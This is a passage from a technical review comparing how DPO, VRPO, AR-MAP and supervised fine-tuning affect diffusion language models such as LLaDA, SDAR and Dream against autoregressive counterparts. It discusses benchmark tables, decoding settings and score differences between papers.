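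The autoregressive models also gained little on GSM8K, so LLaDA's small gain there doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with diffusion. On MATH they gained 1.0 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for LLaDA. But this comparison is rough because the training differed. Lai and colleagues went through the pairs eight times with $\beta=0.4$, for about 625 updates, while LLaDA's usual recipe uses one pass with $\beta=0.2$, for about 156 updates. Step-DPO also computes the likelihood of a single step given the earlier ones, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the earlier steps visible in the same way. Qwen2 had also been trained on 299,000 worked solutions beforehand.

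Who wrote the pairs may matter too. When Lai and colleagues replaced Qwen2's own corrected steps with steps written by GPT-4, Qwen2's gain on MATH fell from 1.0 to 0.3 points. All the steps in the dataset are off-policy for LLaDA, and its gain of 0.4 is close to Qwen2's 0.3. Exact likelihoods don't guarantee a large gain either, since plain DPO on 5,000 pairs raised Qwen2's MATH score by only 0.2 points.

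The choice of data changed LLaDA's GSM8K score more than the choice of estimate did. Replacing naive DPO with VRPO raised the score by 2.6 points with the internal pairs and 1.7 with the open ones. Replacing the open pairs with the internal ones raised it by 3.6 points under naive DPO and 4.5 under VRPO. However, the internal set is 35 times as large as the open one and covers far more than maths.

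### Decoding settings

Differences between samplers can affect scores as much as training does. Zhu and colleagues tuned the answer length and block length separately for each model and benchmark, then reported the best result. For GPQA, LLaDA answers in 64 tokens and LLaDA 1.5 in 256, which gives LLaDA 1.5 more room to reason. Zhu and colleagues list the chosen settings for these two models but not for the naive DPO model. If they searched less widely for that model, its scores are too low by comparison.

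On three benchmarks they also give results for each sampler, before and after VRPO:

| Sampler | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion sampling | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |
| Blocks from left to right | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |

VRPO improves all three scores under two of the samplers, but lowers two of them under low-confidence remasking over the whole answer. The reported gains on HumanEval and IFEval come from comparing LLaDA under low-confidence remasking with LLaDA 1.5 sampled in blocks. Using blocks for both models would make these gains slightly larger, so the difference in samplers does not explain them.

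Scores for the same model also vary between papers. LLaDA 8B Instruct's official score on GSM8K is 69.4, but *dLLM* (2026), an open framework for training and testing diffusion models, reports 74.7, and Zhu and colleagues use a baseline of 78.6. The highest and lowest scores differ by 9.2 points, about twice the gain from VRPO, even though the weights are the same.

Two papers disagree on whether coupled-GRPO raises or lowers DiffuCoder's score on HumanEval+. Gong and colleagues reported a rise from 65.2 to 68.3. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) reported a fall from 65.9 to 63.4. Both papers reported a gain of about five points on the full version of BigCodeBench.

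Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MTBench add another uncertainty, because GPT-4 grades the answers and may give higher scores to a style that LLaDA 1.5 learned from stronger models' responses in its training data.

### DPO on related autoregressive and diffusion models

*AR-MAP* is the closest published work to the full experiment. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and on the diffusion models derived from them, SDAR 8B and Dream 7B. They took the maths prompts from the MATH training set, and the helpfulness and truthfulness prompts from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback.

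On SDAR they also tried VRPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its log-likelihood divided by its length, and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a set margin. The table gives changes in points on the four benchmarks that don't use a judge model. The AR-MAP rows are for a different method, explained below.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH500 | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
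|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DPO | +2.1 | +8.2 | +10.1 | +4.3 |
| SDAR 8B, DPO | +0.1 | +0.4 | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| SDAR 8B, VRPO | +1.3 | +0.8 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SDAR 8B, SimPO | +0.1 | −1.4 | +4.4 | +4.0 |
| SDAR 8B, AR-MAP | +0.5 | +1.8 | +7.1 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | +1.0 | +11.2 | +8.9 | +2.4 |
| Dream 7B, DPO | +3.2 | +0.6 | +21.1 | +2.8 |
| Dream 7B, AR-MAP | +2.8 | +2.8 | +34.1 | +3.7 |

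On SDAR, VRPO beats plain DPO on three of the four benchmarks, so its advantage isn't specific to LLaDA. The two kinds of model differ most on MATH500, where DPO added 8 to 11 points to the autoregressive models and less than one to the diffusion models.

It would be easy to blame the ELBO for this, but the AR-MAP results suggest otherwise. AR-MAP trains only the autoregressive model, with exact likelihoods, and adds the resulting change in its weights to the diffusion model:

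$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{diffusion}}+\gamma\,\big(\theta_{\mathrm{AR}}^{\mathrm{DPO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{AR}}\big).$$

AR-MAP uses masked likelihood estimates only to choose the scale $\gamma$. Lin and colleagues try increasing values and keep the one at which the new model correctly ranks the most pairs in a sample of 4,096 training pairs. The best values lie between 2 and 4, and exceeding the best value can sharply reduce accuracy, as when SDAR's score on GSM8K drops from 90.8 at $\gamma=2$ to 60.4 at $\gamma=3$. Even at the best scale, AR-MAP adds only 1.8 points to SDAR's MATH500 score and 2.8 to Dream's. Noise in the ELBO can't explain these small gains, because DPO never used the ELBO.

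A more likely reason is that the models started from different stages of training. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 were base models with no instruction tuning, while SDAR and Dream had already been instruction-tuned. SDAR and Dream had probably already learned some of what DPO taught the base models, such as how to set out an answer. Batch sizes also differed, at 128 for the autoregressive models and 32 for the diffusion models. Lin and colleagues mention sampling eight responses per prompt, but they don't make clear whether both kinds of model were trained on the same responses.

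Much of Dream's large improvement on IFEval may only make up for unsuitable prompts or decoding settings, since the model starts at 27.9 in this study but scores 63.0 in tests by Qin and colleagues.

The two judged benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, are harder still to interpret. Lin and colleagues say they compare each model with itself before training and count ties as wins. The untrained SDAR should then score at least 50%, but it scores 31.3% on AlpacaEval. Either the comparison model was different or the judge favoured answers shown in one position.

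### The same supervised data in both models

Qin and colleagues controlled the data more tightly, but they studied supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. They trained the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 7B and the base version of the diffusion model Dream on the same 100,000 worked maths solutions, then did the same with a matching pair of code models. In each pair, the two models' weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 for maths and 0.016 for code, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding the autoregressive model's weight change to the diffusion model recovered much of the gain from training the diffusion model directly, and the two changes altered its internal states in similar ways.

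Qin and colleagues also added to Dream's base model the whole weight difference between Qwen2.5 7B and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning. Dream's score rose from 66.5 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 20.8 to 40.2 on MATH500, where Dream's own instruction-tuned model scores 38.4. Adding Dream's instruction-tuning difference to Qwen2.5 lowered its GSM8K score from 62.5 to 56.0. They suggest that the transfer to Dream works because Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. If so, it wouldn't work for LLaDA, which wasn't initialized from an autoregressive model.

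Reinforcement learning by itself carried over less well. Qin and colleagues took the parameter changes from training an autoregressive code model with AceCoder's rule-based rewards and added them to DiffuCoder, whose average over three code benchmarks went from 55.5 to 55.4. Training DiffuCoder directly with coupled-GRPO gave 56.9, and a weighted average of the two sets of changes gave 60.5. They chose the weighting using one of the benchmarks, so the 60.5 is probably a little high.

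For rewards, the ESPO ablation showed that the outcome can depend on the ratio and the likelihood estimate even when the task stays fixed, but it did not include a matching autoregressive run. For preferences, the missing experiment would require only modest changes to Qin and colleagues' setup. It would keep the same two base models, replace the worked solutions with UltraFeedback, and train Dream separately with each likelihood estimate.
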